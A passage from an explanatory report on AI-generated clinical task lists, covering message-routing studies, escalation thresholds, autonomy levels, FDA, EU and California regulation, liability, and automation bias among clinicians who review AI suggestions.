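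Logistic regression's results are less impressive than they look because it flagged 913 of every 1,000 messages. A tool had to score at least 80 per cent in both columns to be fit for use without a physician. No tool did, and neither did any of the 217 combinations in which the tools voted or the 156 in which two tools had to agree.

Basu and colleagues recommend using a sensitive tool as a first screen and having clinicians read whatever it flags. Their proposed screen flags 729 of every 1,000 messages and catches 85.5 per cent of the hazards, but picking 729 messages at random would catch about 73 per cent. A second proposal sends a clinician every message that at least two of the 13 tools flagged. It flags 878 of every 1,000 messages and catches 93.9 per cent of the hazards, compared with about 88 per cent for a random choice of the same size. Most of the safety in both schemes comes from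 the number of messages clinicians read, and the figures assume that clinicians recognise every hazard they see.

The physicians agreed well about which messages contained a hazard (kappa 0.82), so the hazards don't seem to have been especially hard to spot. The tools were given each message in isolation, with no way to get more information from the patient, and stronger language models have since been released. Software that generates a task list would usually have the chart too and might do better, but it would be unwise to assume so without a test.

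Adding examples didn't help here either. Basu and colleagues gave the language models eight similar labelled messages each time. On 41 scenarios written by physicians, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then caught every hazard. On the real messages, they caught 22 and 26 per cent of hazards, fewer than with instructions alone.

In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) reviewed systems trained on synthetic clinical messages and conversations. They found that small trained classifiers are often competitive with language models given only instructions. Most of the studies also tested on synthetic text, so a clinic choosing between methods would learn more from testing them on a few hundred of its own messages.

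### Routing systems in use

*Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest system with published numbers, which Kaiser Permanente in Northern California has run inside its electronic record since May 2022. The software labels each patient message by topic, and a regional team of medical assistants, telephone staff, pharmacists and physicians tries to deal with the message before it reaches the patient's own physician. Nurses with triage experience labelled more than 20,000 messages to train the software. The developers added a label only once the team had agreed how to handle that kind of message.

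Patients sent 4.7 million messages between April and August 2023. The software gave 77.6 per cent of them at least one label, most often "medications", and marked 7.6 per cent as possibly urgent. The regional team resolved 31.9 per cent of the messages it looked at. According to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process*, medical assistants and telephone staff resolved 21.4 per cent, physicians 7.2 per cent and pharmacists 3.3 per cent. Physicians therefore still handled more than a fifth of the resolved messages, though not the physicians the patients had written to.

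The study counts messages but doesn't report how often labels were wrong or whether patients got good answers. Many messages fit more than one category. Of the 359,144 messages marked as possibly urgent, 148,357 also had the medication label. If the software sent every medication message to a pharmacist, it could misroute about four in ten of the possibly urgent messages, so the urgent label has to take priority. More than a million messages had no label, and the software needs a safe default for those.

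The Smart Messaging Tool, which Kaiser's sister group in Southern California has used since March 2023, labels messages by topic and moves the most serious ones to the top. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that, in an analysis of more than 3 million messages, the tool was 81 per cent accurate, compared with 44 per cent for the old system, in which patients marked urgency themselves. The developers deliberately accepted more false alarms for serious symptoms, even though this lowered the tool's scores on conventional measures.

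Clinicians got to high-priority messages in 5 hours instead of 22. TechTarget calls this the time to respond, but The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top of the inbox* describes it as the time to receive and read the message, which doesn't include replying. The group also set up a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the 17-hour reduction was due to the hub. Khang Nguyen, the group's chief healthcare information officer, said that they hadn't found a financial return, and that the benefit lies in cases such as a patient who can't move an arm and doesn't realise how urgent that is. The University of California, Los Angeles also ranks messages by risk, using a tool described in *Utilizing artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2023).

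Emory Healthcare in Atlanta has tested software that also routes messages. For 14 days, a trained classifier sorted messages to participating physicians into five classes and routed 469 conversations. Staff first interacted with these conversations about an hour sooner than with 402 unrouted ones from the same period. They also resolved them 22.5 hours sooner and with two fewer interactions per conversation, a drop of 40 per cent. The classifier was 97.8 per cent accurate, which would mean it mislabelled about ten conversations.

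These improvements are large and, unlike the Californian figures, are measured against a comparison group from the same period. But two weeks is a short time, and faster resolution doesn't always mean correct resolution. Switchboard MD, an AI company, funded the test, and one of its employees and two of its consultants were among the researchers.

Duke has been more cautious, and nurses in its endocrinology clinics still decide where every message goes. A language model labels each message in their shared inbox, and they see the label before opening the message, so they can handle similar requests together and look for urgent ones first. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports that average turnaround has fallen from about three days to one. This is the team's own observation, and its formal evaluation was only beginning in February 2026. The next step is to automatically route simple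 requests, such as scheduling and insurance forms.

A wrong label at Duke delays a nurse by a few seconds if she reads the message and ignores the label. The same mistake at Emory would send the message to someone else. This makes Duke's design the safer starting point for a task list, as long as the nurses read the messages and don't just sort by label.

### When to escalate

Since no tool is certain about urgency, a clinic has to decide how much doubt is enough to escalate a task. The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that missing an urgent task costs 50 times as much as escalating one needlessly, and let p be the chance that the task is urgent. If the task stays in the ordinary queue, the expected cost is 50 × p. If it goes to a clinician straight away, the expected cost is 1 × (1 − p), because the escalation is wasted only when the task wasn't urgent. Escalating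 is better when

50p > 1 − p, or 51p > 1, or p > 1/51

which is just under 2 per cent. More generally, if a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(R + 1).

Suppose the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that Mrs Pritchard's diuretic task is urgent. Leaving it has an expected loss of 50 × 0.10 = 5, while escalating it has an expected loss of 0.90, so it should go to a doctor now even though it is probably not urgent. For a routine cardiology booking with a 1 per cent chance of being urgent, the expected losses are 0.50 and 0.99, so it can wait.

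With a threshold this low, most escalations will be needless. If a clinic escalated only tasks right at the threshold, there would be 50 false alarms for every urgent task. That is acceptable if 50 is the right ratio, but a program can't determine the ratio. The clinicians who will deal with the false alarms should help set it, and the clinic should write it down.

The calculation also explains why the results from the Medicaid messages are so discouraging. One of the tools that Basu and colleagues tested penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 1 in 26, or 3.8 per cent. At that ratio, a clinic with no software should have a clinician read every message, because 8.25 per cent contain a hazard. Of the 244 messages that at most one of the 13 tools flagged, ten (4.1 per cent) contained a hazard, which is still slightly above the threshold.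 With only ten hazards, the true rate could be lower, but the tools hadn't clearly identified any messages that were safe to leave unread.

The formula relies on the software's probabilities being accurate. Of the tasks the software rates at 2 per cent, about 2 in 100 should turn out to be urgent. Basu and colleagues found that their tools' probabilities fitted the real messages poorly, even though they had first adjusted the probabilities on a separate set. If a clinic applied 1/51 to such probabilities, the rule's precision would not make its decisions reliable.

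It also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but false alarms do more harm when the queue is long. One extra task barely affects a doctor with three waiting, but if she has ninety, it delays the others, some of which may be urgent. A clinic that expects many escalations needs enough staff to handle them, or a further ranking within the urgent queue.

### How routing goes wrong and who could notice

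The easiest failure to spot is a task assigned to a role without the authority to do it. A nurse who opens Mrs Pritchard's diuretic task knows that she can't prescribe, and comparing performerType with owner would catch the error earlier. Frequent forwarding is a warning sign. *A Retrospective Analysis of Provider-to-Patient Secure Messages* found that another clinician had been involved in 24 per cent of nurses' replies in primary care and 43 per cent in specialist clinics, compared with 2 and 1 per cent of physicians' replies. Much of this may be good teamwork, but it suggests that work sent to a nurse often still reaches a doctor.

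A task in a shared inbox can go undone because each team member can assume that somebody else will take it. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* points out that somebody still has to read each message in a shared inbox and judge its urgency. People doing their usual work are unlikely to notice an abandoned task. A supervisor with a list of unclaimed tasks, oldest first, would see it at once, and a program that checks due dates would also detect it. The clinic could also make one person responsible for the inbox on each shift, with a named deputy.

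Urgent work can reach clerks when it looks administrative. In *OPTIC*, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of administrative messages. In one, a patient asks to reschedule an appointment and also mentions congestion and a headache that hasn't gone away. The request belongs with a scheduler, and the headache is probably from a cold. But a language model that learns from this example may also classify a message as administrative when it mentions a more worrying symptom.

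A task list might say "book cardiology appointment" without giving the hospital's reason for wanting it within a week. A clerk who sees only those words will offer the next free slot, perhaps two months away. She might question the delay if the reason and due date were on the screen, but the clinic can't expect her to judge symptoms. A nurse or doctor would have to check a sample of the clerks' tasks to find such errors, and the sample would need to be large if the chance of an urgent one is 1 in 200. One remedy is to split mixed items, so that the appointment goes to the clerk and the symptom to a nurse.

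Routing can also shift work onto nurses without eliminating it. Before Duke introduced its labelling tool, the endocrinology division had set up a team of nurses to intercept every message to a physician. This protected the physicians, but the nurses now had to sort hundreds of messages a week, including questions about forms and insurance, and patients waited longer as the backlog grew. Each message was in the right place, so a reviewer checking individual assignments would have found nothing to correct. Measuring only physicians' inboxes would have made the change look successful. The nurses will notice such a shift first, and a manager can confirm it by comparing how many tasks each role receives, and how long those tasks take, before and after the change.

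Workloads are often already uneven. Studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that primary care physicians and nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) handle most of the communication during working hours. Software that learns from records of who handled these messages could reproduce the imbalance.

Unequal treatment of patients is the hardest failure to see from inside a clinic. The real messages in Basu and colleagues' study used simpler and more informal language than the physicians' scenarios. Colloquial expressions appeared in 59.1 per cent of the messages and 19.5 per cent of the scenarios. All three language models caught far fewer hazards in the real messages. Wording may not be the only reason, because the scenarios were also built around typical emergencies and two thirds of them contained a hazard. If wording is part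 of the reason, patients who don't write like doctors will wait longer for urgent help.

This risk may be lower when a task list is drawn from a discharge letter, since a clinician wrote the letter, but it returns when the software also uses patients' messages or recorded conversations. Language is another possible source of the risk. Kaiser's system in Northern California labeled 29,120 messages as containing non-English content, which at least lets staff find them.

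A nurse reading one message at a time can't tell that the software misses more emergencies in one group of patients than in another. Somebody has to compare error rates between groups and include the messages and tasks that the software didn't flag. Basu and colleagues could measure missed hazards only because physicians had read all 2,000 messages, including those that every tool had classified as harmless.

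## How far a task may go before a person approves it

Even when Mrs Pritchard's blood test reaches the right nurse, "repeat potassium and creatinine" may be information from a summary of her discharge letter, advice that her doctor order the test, a pended order that needs only a signature, or an order that the software has already placed. The words on the screen could be identical in all four cases, but only the placed order goes ahead without a person acting on it, so somebody has to step in to stop a mistake.

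### A scale from information to independent action

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale. The right-hand column applies each level to the blood test.

| Level | Name | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the sentence in the letter that asks for the test |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend that the doctor order the test |
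| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order for a clinician to sign |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Place the order itself, within limits set in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run the monitoring for months and change the plan as results arrive |

One of the two most important boundaries is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that somebody can release. A doctor who gets advice has to open the order form and choose the test and the date, but she can release a pended order with a click. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If a doctor signs thirty pended orders together, her approval is explicit but is unlikely to be informed or specific to each case.

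At A3, unlike at A2, the software acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. Software that orders potassium tests under a standing order is therefore at A3, even though a doctor signed the standing order last year.

A level applies to one task and one action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels at once. For example, Mrs Pritchard's clinic might let its software book appointments but not place orders.

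| Task | What the software does | Level | With a different set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium and creatinine | Prepares a pended order | A2 | A3 if it places the order under a standing order |
| Book a cardiology appointment | Books a slot | A3 | A2 if a scheduler has to confirm the slot |
| Adjust the diuretic dose | Suggests that a prescriber review the dose | A1 | A2 if it drafts the new prescription |
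| Check clotting for warfarin | Prepares a pended order | A2 | A0 if it only lists warfarin in a summary |
| Follow-up scan of the lung nodule | Nothing | None | A0 if it shows the radiologist's advice |

Nothing on her list is at A4, the level at which a program might adjust her diuretic from week to week based on her weight and blood results. The needless clotting test has the same level as the useful blood test because the scale measures authority, not accuracy. The lung scan has no level because it is missing from the list, so requiring a doctor to sign every entry wouldn't help.

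Liu and Liu propose the scale but haven't tested it. They use it to classify documented systems and made-up scenarios, and acknowledge that this doesn't show the systems are reliable or delegation is safe. It isn't known whether two hospitals would give the same task the same level. The cardiology appointment is a likely source of disagreement if the software puts a request in the schedulers' queue, because one assessor might consider that an action and another advice. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of such agreement, the work involved and the effects on care. They don't treat a higher level as a goal, and they accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice.

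They also recommend two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the software may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice does for a nurse. An "autonomy safety case" sets out the local evidence for giving the software that authority and the remaining risks.

A clinic that reads a vendor's claims should check which scale the vendor uses, because the second level can mean different things on different scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* defines level 2 as advice that a clinician must approve, with no automated changes to the system. On Liu and Liu's scale, A2 is a fully prepared order.

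### The American test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software from this category if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets those criteria. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of that document by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy.

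| Criterion | How it applies to Mrs Pritchard |
|---|---|
| 1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments | It may read the radiologist's report, but may not look for the nodule on the scan |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Her discharge letter and a single potassium result both count |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | It may suggest a review of her diuretic, but may not replace the prescriber's judgment |
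| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently | It should show the sentence in the letter that asks for the blood test |

Software that fails any one of these is a device. It can still be sold, but the FDA's device rules may apply.

An AI-generated task list fits the third criterion quite well. Under the guidance, outputs that meet it include lists of follow-up or next-step options after an office visit, hospital stay or procedure. In one example, the software uses a radiologist's report of low bone density to suggest periodic scans, exercise or a referral. These are options for a professional to consider, but many task lists are written as instructions. A task such as "review the diuretic dose" fits the criterion more easily than "halve the diuretic".

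The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, one of the main changes since the 2022 version is that the guidance makes more explicit room for software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Software that issues a specific directive still fails the third criterion, however, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy without any change in the law. Repeating Mrs Pritchard's blood test could well qualify as the only appropriate option. A single instruction to halve her diuretic dose would be harder to defend, because the dose might reasonably go up, go down or stay the same.

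The revision also changed how the guidance treats time-critical use. The 2022 version treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. The new version deals with it mainly under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA reissued the document on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions, but some of its examples of regulated software still cite "Criterion 3 or 4" for such decisions.

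The guidance doesn't set a number of hours for "time-critical". An alarm for stroke or sepsis is clearly time-critical, and a diuretic decision due in three days probably isn't. In an example close to Mrs Pritchard's case, the guidance counts software as a device if it uses daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar measurements to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care. If her clinic's vendor added such a prediction to the task list, that function would be a device even if the rest of the list wasn't.

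Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA's revised guidance has also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. The FDA recognises errors of commission and omission. It reasons that the bias worsens in urgent situations because people can't properly consider other information, and that a professional in that position isn't reviewing independently. Cooley, a law firm, calls the revision incremental. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation.

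Software can count as a device even when the doctor has time to think. The guidance gives the example of software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor can't see which information from the record it used, how independent its test data were or what drove its recommendations. A task list that reads "arrange scan" and gives no source could also count as a device for similar reasons.

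### Whether nurses and clerks count as reviewers

The FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. Its examples include physicians, registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and pharmacists, so a task list that goes to nurses can pass the test.

A scheduler normally has no such licence. The guidance classifies software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, and by the same logic a clinical recommendation meant for a clerk doesn't meet the third criterion. A separate part of the same law excludes software for purely administrative support, including appointment schedules. "Book cardiology on 18 March" could qualify for that exclusion, but "decide whether this patient needs cardiology this week" could not. It is unclear where medical assistants fit, because many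 hold a certificate from a private body and not a state licence.

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so a developer can't rely on one assessment for a whole task list. It also judges software largely by its intended user. If a developer designs a list for physicians but a busy clinic gives it to front-desk staff, the developer's paperwork would still describe a user who can weigh the evidence.

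A reader who is qualified to review a recommendation may not be allowed to approve it. The nurses who received Mrs Pritchard's diuretic task are health care professionals under the FDA's definition, but they can't prescribe. The federal test is whether the intended reader can examine the basis for a recommendation, while scope of practice determines whether she may approve it. A clinic has to satisfy both requirements, but neither guarantees that she will examine the basis.

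### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems classified as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

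Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This goes further than the FDA's criteria because it covers the hospital as well as the product. A hospital that assigned a junior clerk to oversee dose changes would have trouble complying, however good the software was.

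But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each task in advance. A booking system at A3 could comply if staff could monitor it, reverse its bookings and switch it off. The article also requires that reviewers be aware of automation bias, but a training slide can make them aware without changing how many wrong tasks they accept. HLTH (2026) argues that the law requires people to be able to override AI, while clinical workflows make overriding it impossible.

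A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so the 2028 date applies to most medical software, provided it counts as a device and an outside body has to assess it. The main exception is AI that triages emergency patients, which is on the Act's own list. A program that only copies appointment dates out of letters may not be high-risk.

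### State laws in the United States

California's AB 1979 comes close to a rule about task lists. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), has three provisions that matter here:

- Clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs their care.
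- They may not use AI to perform, on its own, a clinical function that legally requires a licence.
- They may not use AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in such a function.

The law doesn't explicitly require a clinician to review every task, but in practice the second provision requires it for many. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report based on the Mercury News, gives prescribing and ordering tests as examples of what AI may not do alone. In California, Mrs Pritchard's blood test could therefore wait as a pended order, but the software probably couldn't place the order.

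Her cardiology appointment is more complicated. The law excludes booking, cancelling and rescheduling from its definition of decision support, as long as the work doesn't require a licence, but the definition includes recommendations about the "timing of care". Finding a free slot in the week the hospital requested looks like booking, while deciding that she can wait two months looks like a clinical judgment, even though the clerk would see the same calendar entry in both cases.

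The law's final form is a compromise. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), and the union's fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026), argues that licensed professionals should keep making care decisions. The California Hospital Association opposed an earlier version, saying it failed to distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. World Journal reports that the hospitals and the state's medical association became neutral after the bill's author narrowed it. It also reports that neither her office nor the union could name a tool now in use that the law would ban.

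Two other state laws are already in force, but they cover less of a clinic's work. California's AB 3030 requires a clinic to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed provider has reviewed them (AGORA, *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*). If the software texts Mrs Pritchard about her potassium, the clinic can either have a nurse read the message or add a disclaimer. Arizona's HB 2175, which Knight mentions in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, concerns insurers that deny claims or prior authorisations, not clinics that assign tasks.

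Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom also vetoed two bills, though he praised their aims and asked the legislature to try again. One of them, AB 2575, addressed protection for clinicians who override decision support and responsibility when they don't override it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), clinicians keep their professional judgment, but the bill's protections for disagreeing with an algorithm didn't become law.

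### Who answers for a wrong task

When something goes wrong, many people or organizations may be to blame. In an example from Medical Device Network, an AI agent schedules a test for a patient's swollen leg as routine. The swelling is from a blood clot, which travels to the lungs before the test takes place. The physician who ordered the test could be responsible, as could the employee who would once have scheduled it, the health system that approved the workflow, the vendor, or the team that configured the agent.

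No general rule settles this. American malpractice cases usually depend on whether the clinician took reasonable care, and employers are often liable for their employees' negligence. The American Medical Association published a voluntary framework for clinical AI agents on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The table applies that approach to Mrs Pritchard's case.

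| Party | What it controls | A failure it might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Whether this task goes ahead | Approving the clotting test without reading the letter |
| Assigner, who delegates work or sets the routing rules | Who receives the task | Sending the diuretic task to an inbox that no prescriber reads |
| Clinic or hospital | The choice of software, the staffing and the time for review | Giving one doctor 200 tasks to check in ten minutes |
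| Vendor | What the software reads and displays | Using an old medication list without showing its date |

Several of these can be true at once. The doctor who signed the clotting test had the authority to reject it, but if the vendor hid the date of the medication list and the clinic gave her three seconds to review the task, she had little ability to prevent the error. Responsibility for the missing lung scan is harder to assign because nobody signed anything. The patient's doctor still has a duty to follow up a nodule that he knows about or should know about. If the clinic told its doctors that they no longer needed to read discharge letters, it would bear much more of the responsibility.

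HLTH calls a clinician a "liability sink" when she absorbs the blame for a system she can't control. It cites Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, who warned in 2024 that a professional might be negligent for using AI and also for declining to use it. New EU product liability rules shift some of the burden to the vendor. They cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product, so a patient injured by defective software doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless.

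People's sense of who is responsible may also depend on the review step. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) examined responsibility for bad outcomes from AI that prescribes drugs autonomously. Across its scenarios, organisations were held more responsible than individuals, but clinicians accepted more personal responsibility when the system had escalated the case for their review. These are opinions about hypothetical prescribing errors, not court rulings. They do suggest that adding a review step has a downside, because each task sent to a doctor may also transfer some of the responsibility to her.

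### Approval for every task, or only for some

One reason to have a person approve every task is that the software is often wrong. The best model in *PhysicianBench* completed fewer than half of its tasks on a single attempt, and a clinic can't tell in advance which of Mrs Pritchard's tasks is wrong. Mistakes are also usually easier to fix before they leave the list. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that errors by systems that act are faster, harder to trace and more likely to spread before anyone notices than a clinician's misreading of advice.

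The label "low-risk" can also be misleading. The patient with the swollen leg came to harm because of a test booking. The software handled the administrative work correctly but did not identify that this patient couldn't wait. A clinician who approved each booking would have had a chance to catch this.

Letting some tasks go ahead without approval gives the reviewer more time for the rest. Suppose a doctor has 100 minutes a day to check 200 tasks, which is 30 seconds each. If 120 reminders and routine bookings go ahead without her, she has 75 seconds for each of the other 80. But if 2 per cent of the delegated tasks are wrong, two or three errors a day will go out unchecked. Delegation is worthwhile only if those errors do less harm than the ones she catches with the extra time would have done. Whether they do depends on how well people review when they have time.

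HLTH calls the alternative "approval theatre", in which clinicians sign so many things that they give real attention to none. It recommends checkpoints for irreversible acts and high-consequence prescriptions, and fewer elsewhere. Knight describes the same problem at insurers, where reviewers look closely at complex cases and approve the rest in a batch, leaving a name and a timestamp as proof of oversight. Both are opinion pieces, and Knight's comes from a company that sells software to insurers, but a longer queue leaves reviewers less time for each item regardless of the writers' motives.

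Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that AI handle a subset of cases alone, under criteria that people set beforehand. They argue that mandatory human checks add to the workload of overstretched staff, and that people and AI make different kinds of error, so each should do what it does better. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, prefers a more limited arrangement in which the software prepares low-risk work that follows a protocol and links to its sources, and a clinician still reviews it. The system would also deliberately slow people down before high-risk steps.

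*The Clinician's Veto* argues that a safe prescribing system would have to hold back when its confidence is low, bring in clinicians according to the type of uncertainty, and make its reasoning available for audit. Such a system would resemble closely supervised decision support more than an independent agent. Supporters of delegation often want similar limits. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) opposes granting autonomy in advance and would expand a system's authority only as evidence accumulates. The American Medical Association takes the same position.

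*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating care, grants autonomy separately for each combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit. For example, permission to book cardiology appointments after heart failure admissions in one unit wouldn't apply in another unit or after the pathway changes. To gain autonomy, the system must perform promptly, have a stable rate of safety interceptions and take few actions that staff have to undo. If its results later fail to meet set thresholds, including limits on gaps between patient groups, a "circuit breaker" reduces its autonomy.

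A low rate of caught errors is weak evidence that the software can safely book without approval, because it may mean either that the software makes few mistakes or that the checks miss them. Staff can undo only the errors they discover, and fewer people look for errors once bookings go ahead without approval. A clinic that stops approving every booking would still need someone to compare a random sample of bookings with the discharge letters. Otherwise it would have no good way of knowing whether the software was still accurate enough to book without approval.

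## How automation bias arises and how it is measured

A clinic that has a person approve every task relies on that person to reject the wrong ones. Human factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, have long known that people do this badly. Their early evidence came from aviation and industrial control rooms, where operators watch equipment that is nearly always right.

### Attention, effort and authority

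In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention plays the central role. When software handles one task and people must do others by hand, they focus on the manual tasks and watch the automated one less closely, which researchers call complacency. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They argue that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

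People also save effort by checking less when they have decision support. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students prescribed for invented patients on a simulated system. One medicine in each scenario was dangerous for the patient, and the students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference. When they used the reference, they spent about 34 per cent of their time in it without decision support, 18 per cent with correct alerts and 27 per cent with wrong alerts. Saving time on checking is part of what makes decision support useful, but the students also spent less time checking when the alerts were wrong. The researchers had told them that the software could be wrong, shown them how to check it and asked them to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

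People may also treat software as an authority. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) links reliance on algorithms to a perception that they are competent, objective and consistent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians who stop looking for evidence may be transferring responsibility for the decision to the machine. A doctor who sees "Check clotting for warfarin" may assume that the software found something in the chart that she hasn't read. Sometimes she will be right, which makes the habit hard to break, but in Mrs Pritchard's case the suggestion came from an old medication list.

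It is less clear how much a heavy workload contributes. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to check. The paper associates the bias with cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands. Yet an analysis of the students' experiment found that those who missed the dangerous medicine experienced a lower cognitive load than those who didn't. They may have found the work easy because they checked less, so a clinic shouldn't rely on a reviewer's own report that the reviewing is going smoothly.

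### Long sources, fluent text and rare errors

A longer source gives the reviewer more to compare. The students' short scenarios had three medicines and three other facts that might matter, such as an allergy or a test result. The long ones had eight medicines and nine facts. Students spent 33.6 per cent of their time in the drug reference in the short scenarios and 19.5 per cent in the long ones. Given the median time for each kind of scenario, this suggests they read for roughly 18 seconds per medicine in the short scenarios and 8 in the long ones.

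However, this reduced checking didn't lead to more mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the same experiment, found that complexity had no effect on errors from automation bias. But even the long scenarios were much shorter than a hospital discharge letter, and the students didn't have to search a chart for a later entry that overrode an earlier one.

Fluent text may make readers less suspicious. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that language models' smooth explanations make their advice seem more credible. The paper also tested four recent models on business statistics that were too weak to show cause and effect. The models acknowledged this weakness in at least 91.7 per cent of answers to academic questions, but in at most 18.3 per cent of answers to questions that called for practical advice.

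These weren't clinical questions, but a task list consists of practical recommendations, often only a few words long. A task such as "Check clotting for warfarin" leaves out the condition "if she still takes it". The effect on reviewers is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

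When errors are rare, a reviewer has little reason to keep looking for them. Suppose she checks 20 tasks a day and 5 per cent are wrong. She will see about one wrong task a day. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.5 per cent, she will see about one every ten working days, and nearly all her checks will confirm what the software proposed. Patients are better off with the improved software, but she will probably be less likely to catch any particular error.

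PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, cites research that people question a system less once they perceive it as reliable at least 70 per cent of the time. Many task lists could meet that threshold and still contain several wrong entries a day. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are ordinary for a doctor clearing an inbox in the evening.

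### How a list narrows the search

Before the clinic had the software, Mrs Pritchard's doctor would have read the discharge letter and asked what she needed. With four proposed tasks on the screen, the doctor would naturally ask whether those four are right instead. A doctor could judge all four correctly, remove the clotting test and still not order a scan for the lung nodule, because the scan was not on the list.

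In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat wrong advice and missing advice as separate kinds of failure. They studied what happens when either one first occurs after people have repeatedly seen the automation work correctly.

The experiment with students shows how software can draw attention away from a danger. In the scenarios with faulty decision support, the software flagged a harmless medicine but not the dangerous one. Fewer students then looked up the dangerous medicine than when they had no software. This drop did not occur when the software flagged the right medicine.

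The students could see the dangerous medicine because it was on the list of drugs they had been asked to prescribe. A missing task isn't on the screen, so a task list could well have a stronger effect. Provenance links don't solve this problem, because only listed tasks have them. A reviewer can trace the blood test to the sentence that asks for it, but the missing scan has no link to the radiologist's advice.

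*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A reader can easily take the end of a task list as similar reassurance that nothing else needs doing.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers and clinics can measure different parts of this problem:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong tasks accepted ÷ all wrong tasks shown | A doctor approves the clotting test |
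| Under-reliance | Right tasks rejected ÷ all right tasks shown | A doctor deletes the potassium test |
| Right-to-wrong switching | Right first judgments changed to wrong ones ÷ cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice | A doctor who had decided against a clotting test orders one after seeing the list |
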